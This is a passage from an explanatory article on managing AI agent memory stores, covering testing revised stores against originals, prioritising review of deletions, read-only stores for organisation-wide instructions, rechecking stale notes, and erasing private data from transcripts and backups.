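A new store also needs testing before an agent relies on it. Because a dream doesn't change the original store, an operator can run the same tasks with both and keep the old one if the new one does worse. The tests should cover rarely used instructions and facts from the earliest sessions, since ordinary recent tasks would not show that these had been lost.

Reviewing 400 changes by hand would take more than three hours at 30 seconds each, so it is more practical to concentrate on deletions, instructions, and notes that every session will receive. Techzine reports that developers can make a store read-only, which Anthropic suggests for information used across an organisation. Keeping permanent instructions in such a store would stop an agent from rewriting them by mistake.

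The computation required also limits how much a model can check. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers advise rechecking notes more often if the notes are likely to go out of date or the model uses them frequently. A delivery address may need weekly checks, unlike a company's founding date.

Keeping logs and old versions makes it harder to delete private information. If a customer asks a company to erase their address, removing it from the current notes is not enough, because the next revision could copy it back from a transcript. The company also has to delete it from the transcripts, earlier versions and any backups, and then rebuild or check every note that used it.
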